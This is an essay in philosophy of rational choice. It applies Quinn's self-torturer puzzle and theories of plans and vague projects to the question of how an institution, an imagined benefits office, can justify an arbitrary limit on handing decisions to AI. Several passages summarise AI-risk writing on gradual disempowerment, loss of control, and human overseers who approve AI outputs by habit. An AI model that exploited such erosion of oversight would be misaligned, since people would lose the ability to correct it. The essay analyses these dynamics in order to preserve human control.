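# Rational plans, vague projects and arbitrary bright lines for capping delegation to AI

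## The self-torturer puzzle and step-by-step delegation to AI

Can it be rational to hold a limit on delegation to AI if nobody can say why it shouldn't be one step further? Delegation means letting an AI system make, or in effect settle, a decision that a person used to make. An organisation can delegate one kind of decision after another, and the next kind often looks much like the last. Anyone who proposes stopping can expect to be told that delegating one more would do no harm, and that may well be true.

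Philosophers have studied a problem like this since 1990, when Warren Quinn published a thought experiment about a man who accepts money for tiny, permanent increases in an electric current. He gains from each increase but ends up at a level of current he would pay to escape. Proposed solutions include making a plan and keeping to it, pursuing the loosely defined project of a tolerable life, committing in advance to an arbitrary stopping point, and finding that one stopping point is best after all. Whether any of these would justify an institution in holding a limit is a separate question.

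Writers on AI risk describe a similar pattern. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) depicts people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which someone can defend by the time or money it saves. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that incremental progress in AI could leave humans without influence even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power, because machines become more competitive than people in almost every social role. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the separate delegations as "local (and often rational)". If they often are rational, telling people to choose more carefully each time won't help much, because they may already be choosing carefully.

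### Quinn's case

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man he called the self-torturer. According to the 1994 reprint, doctors attach a portable medical device that passes a current through the man's body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and starts at 0. The increments are too small for him to feel. Each week, he may freely try out and compare settings before the dial returns to where it was. He may then stay there or advance one setting. He may never retreat, and each advance earns him $10,000.

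If he goes all the way, he collects $10 million over a little more than nineteen years. By then he is in so much pain that he would gladly give back the money to return to 0. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that this is plausible even if the pain at any one moment is not extreme, since it will last for the rest of his life. Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way. For example, they like to eat and care how they look, but no single mouthful makes a visible difference.

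Take any two neighbouring settings. The higher one feels the same as the lower and brings another $10,000, so he prefers it. With ≻ for "is preferred to", that gives:

1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2, …, 1000 ≻ 999

But he also prefers no pain and no money to severe pain and $10 million, so 0 ≻ 1000. Philosophers call such preferences cyclic because he prefers each option to the one before it, yet prefers the first to the last.

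Orthodox choice theory counts the man's loop of preferences as irrational. On this view, a rational person's preferences are consistent enough for a theorist to represent them as maximising expected utility. Here, the theorist would have to give every setting a number, with a higher number for whichever of two settings the man prefers. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, so 1,000 would need a higher number than 0. But he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so 0 would need a higher number than 1,000, and no assignment can meet both requirements.

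The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* entry uses computers to illustrate an old practical argument against cyclic preferences. Alex prefers type A to type B, type B to type C, and type C to type A, and will pay a dollar for each swap to a type he prefers. He starts with a type C computer and $100. After three swaps, he has a type C computer again but only $97.

The orthodox verdict is that the self-torturer is irrational. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman find this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain what is wrong with how he evaluates the options. It seems sensible both to take $10,000 for an increase one cannot feel and to refuse to live in agony for any sum. They add that the steps need not be undetectable, since most people would accept a large payment for slightly more pain and still turn down a fortune for unending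 agony. That matters for delegation, where a single step may well have a small drawback that people notice.

### Why the series makes a difference

Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer. He faces the same choices, but at each one he has forgotten the earlier ones, reasonably believes that his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He takes the money every time and ends in agony. He seems to have chosen rationally, given what he knew. The ordinary self-torturer makes the same choices and ends at the same setting, yet he seems irrational, and the only difference is that he knew he was in a series.

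They build this into a principle they call Non-Segmentation, on which a rational self-torturer must stop before the end of the series but may accept any single step offered alone. Their test case is Barry, who has chronic back pain. Trustworthy researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will worsen the pain by less than he can notice. Surely he may accept, even if he is already in as much pain as a self-torturer would be at some setting where it would be wise to stop.

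Non-Segmentation rules out the easy answer that a particular step, such as the one from 411 to 412, is simply a bad bargain. If it were, it would also be a bad bargain for someone offered only that step, and under Non-Segmentation no step is. White notes that defenders of orthodox choice theory must therefore reject the principle, and he thinks that in doing so they deny that there is any puzzle to solve.

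White separates three questions that are easy to confuse: why it is irrational to go all the way to 1,000, why it is permissible to stop earlier when the next setting always looks better, and how to choose a stopping point. An answer to one may not answer the others. Drawing a number from a hat would give the self-torturer a place to stop, but it would not explain why he should turn down $10,000 when he got there. A common summary of the puzzle is that a series of rational choices foreseeably leads him somewhere worse than where he began. That summary assumes each choice is rational, and Andreou (2015) calls it a very misleading way of casting the case. For an official defending a limit on delegation, the hard question is why stopping is permissible, because she has to justify refusing a step that, taken alone, is an improvement.

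In the paradox of the heap, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap. The usual reply is that this assumption fails somewhere, even if nobody can say where. The self-torturer's preference for each next setting is harder to give up because, as Asgeirsson argues in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, it follows from the features of the case and is not a separate assumption. Elson disagrees in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* and treats the case as a heap paradox about whether the extra pain is worth the extra money.

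### The benefits office

Suppose a benefits office makes 100 kinds of decision about claims for public support, such as whether a form is complete, whether a claimant's rent has gone up, whether an illness prevents work, and whether to suspend a payment. The office can hand these to AI one kind at a time, and each transfer saves the same sum every year.

At the start the staff can check the AI's output, correct its mistakes and take the work back. No single transfer noticeably weakens that ability. A caseworker who no longer checks rent increases still reads claims all day, knows the regulations and can spot an odd result. After all 100 transfers, though, nobody can do any of this, because the experienced staff have left and their replacements have never decided a claim. The office would give up all its savings to return to where it was before the first transfer. It prefers one transfer to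 none, two to one, and so on up to 100, yet it prefers none to 100.

Suppose the director sees good reason to stop somewhere between 40 and 70 transfers, and picks 55. Her line is arbitrary in placement, since she has no good reason to prefer 55 to 56. A supplier then shows that the 56th transfer would do no noticeable harm. If Non-Segmentation holds for offices as well as for people, the director can accept this and still have a case for refusing the transfer.

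The example is simpler than a real office, where some transfers would do far more damage than others. A person who decides appeals, for instance, probably retains more of the needed knowledge than one who checks that forms are complete. Where a particular transfer does noticeable damage, the office has an ordinary reason to stop short of it. The puzzle applies to the transfers in between. Others have proposed something close to the example's slow loss of ability. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people delegate more because they are less efficient than the AI, their own capacity then atrophies, and resistance becomes increasingly impossible. That is a theory of how the decline might happen, whereas the example assumes that the decline happens.

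### Where the comparison may fail

Unlike Quinn's self-torturer, who can never turn the dial down, an office can often take a decision back, at least for a while. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. This is the most serious disanalogy, and the puzzle mostly goes away for an office that does keep those things, because it can notice that it has gone a step too far and return. But in the invented office, each transfer weakens the ability to return. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report for a "passive" loss of control with a similar result, in which people delegate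 important decisions and these become so complex or opaque that effective oversight is impractical or impossible. Returning may be easy after ten transfers and impossible after ninety, with no clear moment at which that changed.

The office also can't find out in advance what full delegation is like, whereas the self-torturer can feel setting 1,000 every week and then go back. An office that handed over all 100 kinds of decision for a month would learn little, because its staff would still remember how to do the work. So it has to guess where the bad region begins, and it may doubt that there is one. White charges a fully informed self-torturer with irrationality. That charge is weaker against an office that is guessing, though its ignorance also gives it a reason to stop well short of where it thinks the trouble starts.

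Delegation to AI also differs from the puzzle in who makes the choices. The self-torturer is one person who gets both the money and the pain. In an agency, directors come and go, ministers set budgets, and claimants bear many of the mistakes. Among companies, *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that competitors will outpace those that refuse to rely on AI.

Finally, the AI improves over time, whereas setting 300 hurts as much in the tenth year as in the first, so the reasons for stopping there don't change. The 55th transfer may be reckless with this year's system but safe with next year's, so a line that made sense when the director drew it can become too strict. However, better AI does not obviously preserve the staff's ability to find its mistakes, because they get less practice when it makes fewer of them.

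### Kinds of limit

The director can write her limit as a bright line or as a standard. A bright line is a limit that people can apply without judgement, such as a date, a named class of decisions or a number ("no more than 55 kinds of decision"). A standard requires judgement, as does a rule that staff must keep "appropriate" control of the office's decisions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that over-reliance on automated suggestions can erode "meaningful human control", a phrase that would also be a standard if someone wrote it into a rule.

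A standard can be arbitrary too, even though it commits nobody to 55 over 56. Asgeirsson recounts an argument for this by the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, about the law's requirement that prosecution take place "within a reasonable time". Suppose a line of defendants are identical except that each has waited a day longer than the one before. A single day seems unable to make a reasonable delay unreasonable, yet at some point a court must let one prosecution go ahead and dismiss the charges against the next defendant. Endicott does not conclude that precise rules are better, because a precise rule can also be arbitrary when it departs from the reasons behind the law. A bright line lets the office make its arbitrary choice once and in the open, while a standard leaves officials to make it case by case.

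Limits also differ in what they leave for people to do. A reserved decision is one that the rules require a human to make, however good the AI is. The office might reserve the decision to stop someone's payments, so that a caseworker has to read the file and work out the answer. A human-in-the-loop requirement means that a person must approve or review an AI's output before it takes effect. For example, the AI might draft every award letter, with a caseworker approving each one before it goes out.

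The caseworker who signs can let the AI's answer stand. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that overseers who receive too many verification requests may eventually approve by habit, and that a person can have nominal authority over a decision but no real connection to the result. An office delegates a decision whenever it lets an AI settle it in effect, so it could keep a human signature on all 100 kinds of decision and still have delegated every one.

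## Adopting a plan and keeping to it

The most common answer to the puzzle is that the self-torturer should decide at the outset where to stop, and then stop there. Quinn gave this answer himself, and White calls it the standard approach. Once the self-torturer has a plan, one setting differs from the others because he planned to stop there.

Anyone who defends this answer has to explain how the man should choose his stopping point, and why he should stop there when the next setting still looks better. White thinks most of the philosophical difficulty lies in the second question. It may be hard to say whether the man should plan to stop at 290 or 300, but he obviously shouldn't plan to go to 1,000.

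### Choosing where to stop

The philosopher Erik Carlson proposed a rule, which White reports and provisionally adopts. The self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. Suppose this is 300. He prefers 301 to 300, as he always prefers the next setting, but he also prefers some earlier setting, perhaps 120, to 301. If he went on to 301, he would have passed up a setting he likes better.

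Carlson's rule picks out a setting even though the man's preferences are circular. Setting 1 passes the test because he prefers it to 0, the only lower setting, while setting 1,000 fails because he prefers 0 to it. So there is a highest setting that passes, and it is below 1,000.

The rule is hard to follow, though, because he would have to know how he ranks 300 against every lower setting, and for many pairs he may be unable to say. Quinn's remedy, as White reports it, is a filtered series of only widely spaced settings, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on up to 1,000. Over fifty settings the man can feel the difference in pain and weigh it against $500,000. He may find that 300 is better than every earlier setting on the list and that 350 is clearly worse than one of them. Carlson applies his rule to this shorter list and advises using the closest spacing at which a clear reversal of preference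 still appears.

The benefits office could do the same. Suppose it has not yet set a limit, and its officials compare only multiples of ten, from 0 to 100 transfers. For each point they estimate how much the office would save, and how well its staff could still find the AI's mistakes and take the work back. They judge 40 better than every earlier point. They judge 50 worse than 40, because the savings from ten more transfers would not make up for what the staff could no longer do. They think every point after 50 is worse still. So they plan to stop at 40.

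This is more careful than picking a number from a range, but the choice of exactly 40 is still arbitrary. No official believes that 41 would be worse. They counted in tens because ten transfers was the smallest change they could judge with confidence. Officials who needed a gap of twelve would have chosen a multiple of twelve, such as 36 or 48. The exact number depends partly on how finely people can judge, which doesn't affect how much harm the 41st transfer would do.

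Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, doubts that anyone could make a wise plan of this kind at the outset. Despite his weekly trials, the self-torturer at 0 has never lived with either the pain or the money for long, so he can't tell how the two would compare. He finds out gradually as he goes up. The office is in an even weaker position because it has no such trials. A sensible plan must therefore allow for learning, and its defender has to explain why the attractions of the next step don't count as something learned.

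### Why keep to it?

The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) applies Quinn's puzzle to climate policy and compares it to a new year's resolution, where agreeing on the goal is easier than keeping to it. The benefits office reaches the hard part when a supplier offers to automate the 41st kind of decision. Automating it would save money, and nobody would notice any loss. Ordinarily, people should drop a plan when they can see that another would serve them better.

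Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, describes the general problem. It can be rational to follow through on an intention that you would abandon if you reconsidered it. But why should your view when you made the plan count for more than your view when you have to act?

Quinn answers, in a passage White quotes, that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts" still binds, and he counts the person's later preferences among the facts. The self-torturer knew from the start that at 300 he would want to go on to 301. When he does want to, he has learned nothing new, so the wish gives him no reason to reconsider. The officials likewise chose 40 knowing that the 41st transfer would look harmless and save money. A supplier who proves both only confirms what they assumed. But if they discovered that staff were keeping their skills much longer than expected,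 they would have learned something they had not anticipated, and Quinn's principle would no longer bind them to the plan.

But Quinn's principle may be too strict. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, which Hinchman recounts, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you very sick for a while but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and you needn't drink to keep it, so by noon you have nothing to gain from drinking. Yet if intending to drink was a reasonable strategy, and you foresaw all of this, the principle seems to require you to drink. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, raises a related objection to views on which only the ranking you made when you formed a resolution matters. He argues that they leave you too little to do as an agent when the time comes, and make you more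 like a machine.

Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, offers a condition that can separate the two cases. As Holton states this no-regret condition, you would be glad at "plan's end" if you kept to the plan, and you would regret it if you abandoned the plan. Hinchman explains plan's end as the point after which your attitude to the action will not change. Someone who refuses a dessert because of a diet can expect to meet both parts of the condition, while someone who drinks the toxin can expect only to regret it.

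It is less obvious that the self-torturer meets the condition. If he moves from 300 to 301 and stays there, he has another $10,000 and feels no worse, so he has nothing to regret. Bratman's argument therefore depends on what the man would do next, and Bratman says he should expect to continue to 1,000. In a passage that Tenenbaum and Raffman quote, Bratman calls the original decision to stop "his best shot at playing the game without going all the way". If the man won't keep to that decision, there is little reason to think he would keep to a later one.

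On this argument, the step to 301 would be evidence of the slide, because it would show him how he tends to choose. It need not cause the slide, since each later choice would still be up to him. Some decision theorists object to basing choices on that kind of evidence, but Bratman thinks even they should accept the inference here. Tenenbaum and Raffman grant the inference for the sake of argument.

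### Stopping at 26

Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that a rational person should expect to slide. They imagine someone who plans to stop at 25 but, when she gets there, decides to go one setting further and stops at 26. In their version of the puzzle each step pays $100,000, so she has $100,000 more than she planned for. She can't tell the pain from the pain at 25, and she prefers her position to the one she started from. If she is content with this, it is hard to see what was irrational.

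A defender of plans might say that she was lucky to stop. They reply that luck played little part, because she faced no uncertainty and had full control over where she stopped. She also knew that the last setting was unacceptable, so she had good reason to expect to stop before it. Some people may be able to stop only where they planned to, but that isn't true of rational people in general.

The defender could go on to argue that whatever reason she had to stop at 26, she already had at 25, so if it wasn't good enough then, it can't be good enough one step later. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that this assumes an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. They reject that assumption because they think the self-torturer is pursuing a vague project, a tolerable life, that no single step would ruin. On their view he may make a plan, perhaps to avoid deliberating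 every week, but he doesn't have to, and he may reconsider any plan he makes. The Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action III*, about Tenenbaum's 2020 book, goes further and denies that intentions come with rational requirements beyond those that follow from taking the means to one's ends over time.

White thinks the example doesn't refute the plan view but raises a good question that its defenders have to answer. The example does seem to refute Bratman's claim about the slide if he means it to hold for every rational person. The claim could still be a good prediction about a particular office. Officials who allow the 41st transfer because it is harmless have accepted an argument that works just as well for the 42nd, and the next supplier can remind them of it. An office that has made several such exceptions should expect to make more, but one that raised its limit once and then held it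 for ten years has much less reason to worry.

Regret is also an awkward test for an office. Holton describes Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows commitment to whichever of them he is with. He ought to settle on one and persist. But if he is contented by nature, he won't have regrets however things turn out, so the second part of Bratman's condition fails. If he is discontented by nature, he will have regrets either way, so the first part fails. An office that had made all 100 transfers could resemble the contented Yuri, because its new staff might not miss an ability they never had.

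Hinchman worries instead that nobody can expect to have no regrets about an action, because any action may have unforeseen consequences. He thinks the regret that matters is regret at having acted unreasonably, given what you expected at the time. Officials who kept to 40 and then met a budget crisis might wish they had saved more without thinking they had been unreasonable.

Budolfson points out that one-off offers like Barry's challenge any proposed stopping point, including a planned one. Quinn and Bratman can both agree that someone at that point may accept such an offer. If the self-torturer reaches 300 and learns that the doctors will disable the dial after one more step, he is in a situation his plan did not anticipate, and he need not fear that this step will lead to more. Likewise, the office would have a weaker case for refusing the 41st transfer if a law forbade a 42nd.

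### The person who never planned

White's own objection applies to Quinn as much as to Bratman. A self-torturer might make no plan, assume that he will stop before the pain gets too bad, take the money every week, and end at 1,000 in agony. He has plainly gone wrong, but he has broken no rule about revising his intentions, because he never intended to stop at any particular point. White thinks a solution must explain the mistake of every fully informed person who has these preferences and goes all the way.

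A defender of plans can say that the man's mistake was failing to make one. White replies with a second man who also makes no plan but stops at a reasonable setting. The second man may deserve some criticism for not planning, though White finds it hard to say what it would be. But he avoids the first man's main irrationality, so that can't have been the lack of a plan. Likewise, if two offices never set a limit, and one stops at 45 transfers while the other goes on to 100, the lack of a limit can't be the second office's main mistake.

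White concludes that the plan mattered because of the comparisons behind it. Someone who plans at setting 0 compares the possible stopping points with 0 and with one another, while someone who chooses week by week compares each setting only with the one before, so his baseline keeps rising. For any two settings *i* and *j*, with *i* the lower, White would have him ask whether the extra pain at *j* is worth $10,000 × (*j* − *i*). At 301 he should ask whether $3.01 million makes up for all the pain since 0, and whether $1.81 million makes up for the pain added since 120. He can ask this even if he never made a plan.

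Governments can make the week-by-week mistake too. The University of Reading article gives the example of a small rise in British aviation taxes, which might lead to job losses at a regional airport while making a negligible difference to the climate. The tax rise looks pointless when judged alone, and so may every other policy of its size.

### White's Hypothetical-Plan Rule

White's solution is that the self-torturer should choose as if he had had a reasonable plan all along. He may go from one setting to the next only if that step would have belonged to some plan that he could reasonably have adopted at the outset. The general version, which White calls the Hypothetical-Plan Rule, tells an agent not to take a step when five conditions hold:

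1. At some earlier time, the agent knew enough to plan for the period in which the step falls.
2. Some of the plans available at that time were unreasonable, given the alternatives.
3. The agent knew both of these things, or should have known them.
4. Among the plans still open now, any that includes the step would have been unreasonable to adopt at the earlier time, and at least one that rules it out would have been reasonable.
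5. No relevant circumstance has changed in a way that the agent could not reasonably have foreseen.

If the rule gives conflicting answers for different periods, the longest period takes priority.

The director judged that any stopping point from 40 to 70 transfers would be reasonable. Suppose her office never set a limit, has made 70 transfers and is considering another. It may not have known enough at the start to choose an exact number, but White allows that a rough plan takes less knowledge than a detailed one, and the office did know that it should not plan to hand over everything. It can still stop at 70, and every plan that includes a 71st transfer goes beyond the reasonable range, so it should refuse the transfer unless something unforeseen has happened.

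Now suppose the office has made only 55 transfers. A plan to stop at 60 would have been reasonable, and it includes the 56th transfer, so the rule does not forbid that transfer. The office may also refuse it, since a plan to stop at 55 would have been reasonable too. White can treat Tenenbaum and Raffman's example the same way, since the woman who stopped at 26 did nothing wrong if 26 was a reasonable place to plan to stop. But the rule then permits the director to stop at 55 without giving her a reason to prefer 55 to 56. She also can't say exactly where the reasonable range ends, so close to 70 her officials could disagree about whether the rule forbids the next transfer.

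The rule is less useful to someone who has already gone too far. At setting 998 the self-torturer has no reasonable plan left to follow, and White doubts that planning to stop at 998 would have been any more or less unreasonable than planning to stop at 999. He thinks the plans available at the start no longer matter by then, though the rule might still apply from some later starting point. An office that has made 85 transfers could ask what plan would have been reasonable after 80.

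### Is the rule ad hoc?

White expects the objection that he has invented a rule to fit one puzzle. People don't normally consult plans they might have made but didn't. The rule also makes them weigh past gains and losses, along with options they no longer have, which looks like the sunk cost fallacy.

He replies in part that the rule seldom changes what anyone should do. Last week he couldn't have made a detailed plan for answering today's email, so the rule doesn't apply to it. He could have decided last night whether to make coffee before walking the dog, but his reasons would have been the same as this morning's, so the rule leads to the same choice as ordinary deliberation. It usually leads to the same choice as the advice against throwing good money after bad, too, because nobody would have planned to put more money into a failed venture.

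He also offers a case where the rule makes a difference and seems to give the right answer. You have promised to pick up some milk on the way home, and it isn't urgent. There is a shop on your route, and the only other place to buy milk is a late-night market out of your way. If the shop happened to close early, the inconvenience of going to the market would excuse you for arriving without any. But if you miss the shop's closing time because you went to the pub with friends, you should go to the market. Going to the pub was not wrong, and neither was planning to go there and then to the market, but planning to go to the pub and then straight home would have been planning to break your promise.

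White explains this by saying that you have to answer for the whole evening and not just for the last decision in it. The self-torturer is in the same position. When he moves from 399 to 400, he also completes a move from 0 to 400, and someone can ask him to defend that even though he never intended the longer move as such. He knew from the outset that some ways of going on would be crazy, and he knew, or should have known, what he was doing.

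The milk case may not support as much as White needs, because it involves a promise. The person waiting for the milk has a claim on you, and that could explain why you can't use an inconvenience of your own making as an excuse. The idea that someone must answer for a whole series of choices fits the benefits office better than it fits Quinn's self-torturer, because a public agency owes people an account of its choices and he owes nobody an account of his pain.

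### What a plan gives an institution

An office that has adopted a limit has reasons to keep it that don't depend on a slide. Bratman gives two general reasons for settling on plans in advance: people have limited time and attention for reasoning, and they need to predict what they will do in order to coordinate. Both apply to the director who picked 55. If she reopened the question whenever a supplier offered another harmless transfer, she might have little time for anything else. The office also recruits and trains caseworkers for the 45 kinds of decision that remain, and managers arrange their teams around them. A year later, moving to 56 would disrupt some of this, so she has a reason to prefer 55 that she didn't have when she chose it. The reason is modest, and a large enough saving could outweigh it. But she can give the supplier this reason while agreeing that the 56th transfer would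 do no noticeable harm to the staff's ability to check the AI.

An office that never set a limit can't appeal to any of this, and on Quinn's and Bratman's accounts it has no plan to break. White's rule still lets other people criticise the office. Its managers may be able to defend every transfer separately, with figures showing that none made a noticeable difference, but an auditor can ask them to defend the whole move from 0 to 85. If no plan they could reasonably have adopted at the start went that far, they should have stopped sooner, even if the auditor can't name the transfer they should have refused.

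## Treating human control as a vague project

Tenenbaum and Raffman think there may be no such transfer for the auditor to name, because someone can go wrong over a series of choices without going wrong in any one of them. They call this top-down irrationality, and they draw the idea from ordinary long projects, such as writing a book.

### How a book gets written

Suppose you are writing a book. It is vague how good the book has to be and how long you may take over it. You have to do a great deal of typing, but you could skip any particular minute of it and still finish. One afternoon you are reading the newspaper and wonder whether to read one more article. You would enjoy it, but you go back to work, only because you want the book written. When the book is done, you realise that you would have finished it even if you had read the article. You probably don't regret going back to work, and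 there is nothing irrational about that. Yet you would never have finished the book if you had done something else every time you preferred to.

Tenenbaum and Raffman call this a vague project. Such a project has a vague goal, but it must also be one whose success no single act can settle. Someone who wanted to give hair-growth products to all and only bald people might be able to do it by pressing a button. Although "bald" is vague, that one act would settle how well she did, so her project would not be vague in this sense. No single act settles whether you write an acceptable book, so nobody can judge a minute's typing by whether it brings success.

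They look at the writer from two perspectives. From the extended perspective, you consider the whole period and ask whether your actions added up to an acceptable book without unduly compromising your other projects. From the punctate perspective, you consider the actions open to you at a single moment and what each would contribute on its own. From the punctate perspective, the newspaper looks better than writing at four o'clock, and something or other will look better on many later occasions too.

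A vague project therefore brings a requirement and a set of permissions. You must do enough writing over the whole period, which follows from the ordinary requirement to take the necessary means to your ends. At many moments you may write even though you would rather do something else. Without those permissions you could never rationally do enough, but you don't have to use one at any particular moment. If you never use one, you have been irrational, even though nobody can identify the moment when you were.

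Tenenbaum and Raffman quote the decision theorist Paul Weirich for the opposing view, which they think many people hold without stating it. Weirich thinks swimming the English Channel is rational only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing are all the best thing to do at the time. This is the main point in dispute. If Weirich is right, a writer who always slightly prefers reading the newspaper to working on her book must either change her preferences or give up the book. Tenenbaum and Raffman think an ordinary writer doesn't have to do either.

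Tenenbaum develops the account in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), which he summarises on The Brains Blog. His example there is baking a cake, with breaks to listen to the radio. He can't use a break to help a friend move house, because he would ruin the cake. But he sees no last millisecond at which he could switch off the radio and still bake an acceptable cake, or at least none that he could know of. He also thinks no moment for switching it off is ideal, since he could always listen for a millisecond longer. Tenenbaum concludes that settling for "enough" is rational with ends like these, even for someone with unlimited brainpower, because there is no best option. This differs from the common defence of settling for "enough" as a shortcut for people who can't work out what is best.

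### When someone may refuse

Not every aim brings such permissions. Suppose you want to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops. You may skip any of the first six, but if you skip them all, you must stop at the seventh. The book is different because there is no particular minute in which you have to type, however little you have written.

Tenenbaum and Raffman call typing a general means to the book. They say that a project is "generally implicated" at some time if you could then perform an action of a certain type, and four conditions hold:

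1. While you pursue the project, you will have several chances to perform actions of that type.
2. If you never performed any, the project would fail.
3. No particular one of these actions is necessary or sufficient for success, or could be known to be.
4. You know that the other conditions hold.

The self-torturer has the vague project of living relatively free of pain, and refusing an advance is a general means to it. So he may refuse at 300, although he prefers 301. If this were his only project, he could also refuse at 0. But he also has the vague project of making enough money, and he would fail at it if he refused from the start. Together, the two projects leave him a range of settings with blurred edges in which he has enough money and not too much pain, and he may stop anywhere in it. If he goes on to 1,000, he has been irrational, even if no single advance was irrational.

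The conditions also explain why one-off offers are different. Barry, the man with back pain who could earn $100,000 for one injection, gets only one such offer. His project of a life with little pain therefore doesn't make it permissible to refuse, and Tenenbaum and Raffman think he should take the money. If scientists were running similar experiments all over his university, it would be permissible for him to refuse.

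### The office's case for refusing

The benefits office could treat human control, meaning people's ability to direct and correct its decisions, as a vague project. People would have to be able to find the AI's mistakes, change how it decides, and take the work back. The project is vague about how many mistakes they would have to find and how quickly they would have to take over. Refusing a transfer of work to the AI would be the general means of pursuing the project.

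The office gets repeated chances to refuse because the supplier offers one kind of decision at a time. If the supplier instead offered a single contract for 60 kinds, the office would face one choice with a large, visible effect on its staff, and could weigh that effect against the savings in the ordinary way.

The invented example assumes that the project would fail if the office never refused a transfer. In a real office, this is the condition most open to dispute. Staff might, for instance, keep their skills by deciding a sample of claims by hand every month. If that worked, the office could accept all 100 transfers and still correct the AI, so it couldn't use this argument to defend a refusal.

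No single refusal is necessary, since the staff would be about as capable after 41 transfers as after 40. No single refusal is sufficient either, because the supplier will return with another offer. The office also has no last chance like the seventh shop. If it has accepted 99 transfers, refusing the hundredth won't bring its experienced staff back. A transfer that did noticeable damage by itself would not meet this condition.

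The office must also know all this, and a large agency might not. If each department signs its own contracts and sees only two or three transfers, the agency is in much the same position as the amnesiac self-torturer, who doesn't know he is in a series. Someone therefore has to count the transfers across the whole agency. Tenenbaum and Raffman mention a looser version of their conditions that requires belief instead of knowledge. This version would suit an office better, since officials can only estimate what repeated transfers will do to their staff.

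If all four conditions hold, the director can refuse the 41st transfer while agreeing with everything the supplier says about it. Her reason is that the office must refuse some transfers or it will lose something it isn't willing to lose, and this is one it may refuse. This reason doesn't depend on an earlier plan, so an office that never set a limit can also give it. The supplier could reply that she might just as well accept this transfer and refuse the next, and on this account he would be right.

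### White's radiation case

White objects that the permission needs limits, and that Tenenbaum and Raffman say too little about what those limits are. Suppose you are partway through writing an article when a nuclear power plant near your workplace malfunctions, and the authorities recommend leaving the area for a few weeks. Staying would probably shorten your life considerably, while leaving wouldn't harm the article, because the deadline is far off and you can easily write at home. It would be absurd to stay and type, even though typing at your desk is a general means to finishing the article.

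Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that there are limits. You may not keep typing while a loved one is in a burning building, for example. But the most natural limit would undo their solution. Suppose one option would by itself substantially advance an important project, while neither taking nor forgoing the other would make an appreciable difference to any project. It seems plausible that you should take the first. That explains why you should flee the radiation, but it also means that the self-torturer should take the $10,000 every week, because the money advances one of his projects and a single refusal makes no appreciable difference to the other.

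Perhaps the best reply is that always following this principle would defeat some projects but not others. Evacuations are rare, so you could interrupt your article for every one and still finish it. But a self-torturer who followed the principle every week would end at setting 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman could therefore accept the principle except where always following it would defeat one of your projects. That exception fits their reason for believing in the permissions, which is that nobody could rationally complete a vague project without them.

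The same reply lets the office distinguish rare emergencies from recurring pressures. Suppose a flood leaves thousands of people waiting for emergency payments, and the AI could decide those claims for a month. The director shouldn't refuse on the ground that refusing helps preserve human control, because floods are rare and the office could make exceptions for them while keeping its staff's abilities. A tight budget is different because it can come every year. If it always outweighed the director's permission to refuse, the office would end up accepting every transfer.

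The reply doesn't tell anyone which offer to refuse. White thinks it is still mysterious how the self-torturer should apply a judgement about the whole series to the decision in front of him, so he turns to the plans the self-torturer could have made. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that knowing when to stop requires nothing more than using a permission and completing one's projects acceptably.

### Are these aims really vague?

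In *Do we have Vague Projects?*, Chappell (2016) doubts that people have vague projects, except perhaps whimsical ones. In his view, it would be strange to want a book that reaches some vague level of sufficiency. Authors want to write a better book and to spend less time on it, and they trade one against the other. Likewise, someone who says she wants a restful night's sleep really wants a more restful night rather than a less restful one. He suggests testing any project described in vague words by asking whether the words capture what the person fundamentally wants or are a convenient way of talking about something that comes in degrees.

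Human control of the office seems to come in degrees. Being "able to correct the office" depends on quantities such as the share of serious mistakes that staff would find and the number of weeks they would need to take the work back. It is always better for staff to find more mistakes and to need less time. If so, the director shouldn't concede that the 41st transfer does no harm, because it slightly reduces the control she wants to keep, even if nobody would notice. That helps her to refuse, but it also invites the supplier to ask whether the savings outweigh the loss, and to suggest that some exact number of transfers would be best.

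One answer is that a person can want something by degrees without having a price for every loss of it. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe the self-torturer as someone whom money can compensate for pain up to a vague threshold, but not beyond it. An office could likewise accept somewhat slower correction of mistakes in return for savings, yet refuse any sum for an arrangement in which nobody could correct them. The vague boundary would then be between the trades it accepts and those it refuses. Chappell also allows that two goods may be only roughly comparable, though he denies that this makes either of them vague. Rough comparability might be enough for the director, because it could leave a range of stopping points with none clearly best.

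Chappell gives one possible exception, a child on a first flight who wants to be inside a cloud for its own sake. It may be vague whether the plane was ever fully inside one. A public office might be another exception. If a law told it to keep "effective" human control, its officials would have to satisfy that word, whatever the underlying quantities. But Chappell could treat them as he treats an author who only wants a book good enough to earn a promotion. The officials may simply want a court not to rule against them, and whether it does is not vague. Those who wrote the law presumably cared about mistakes and delays, which come in degrees.

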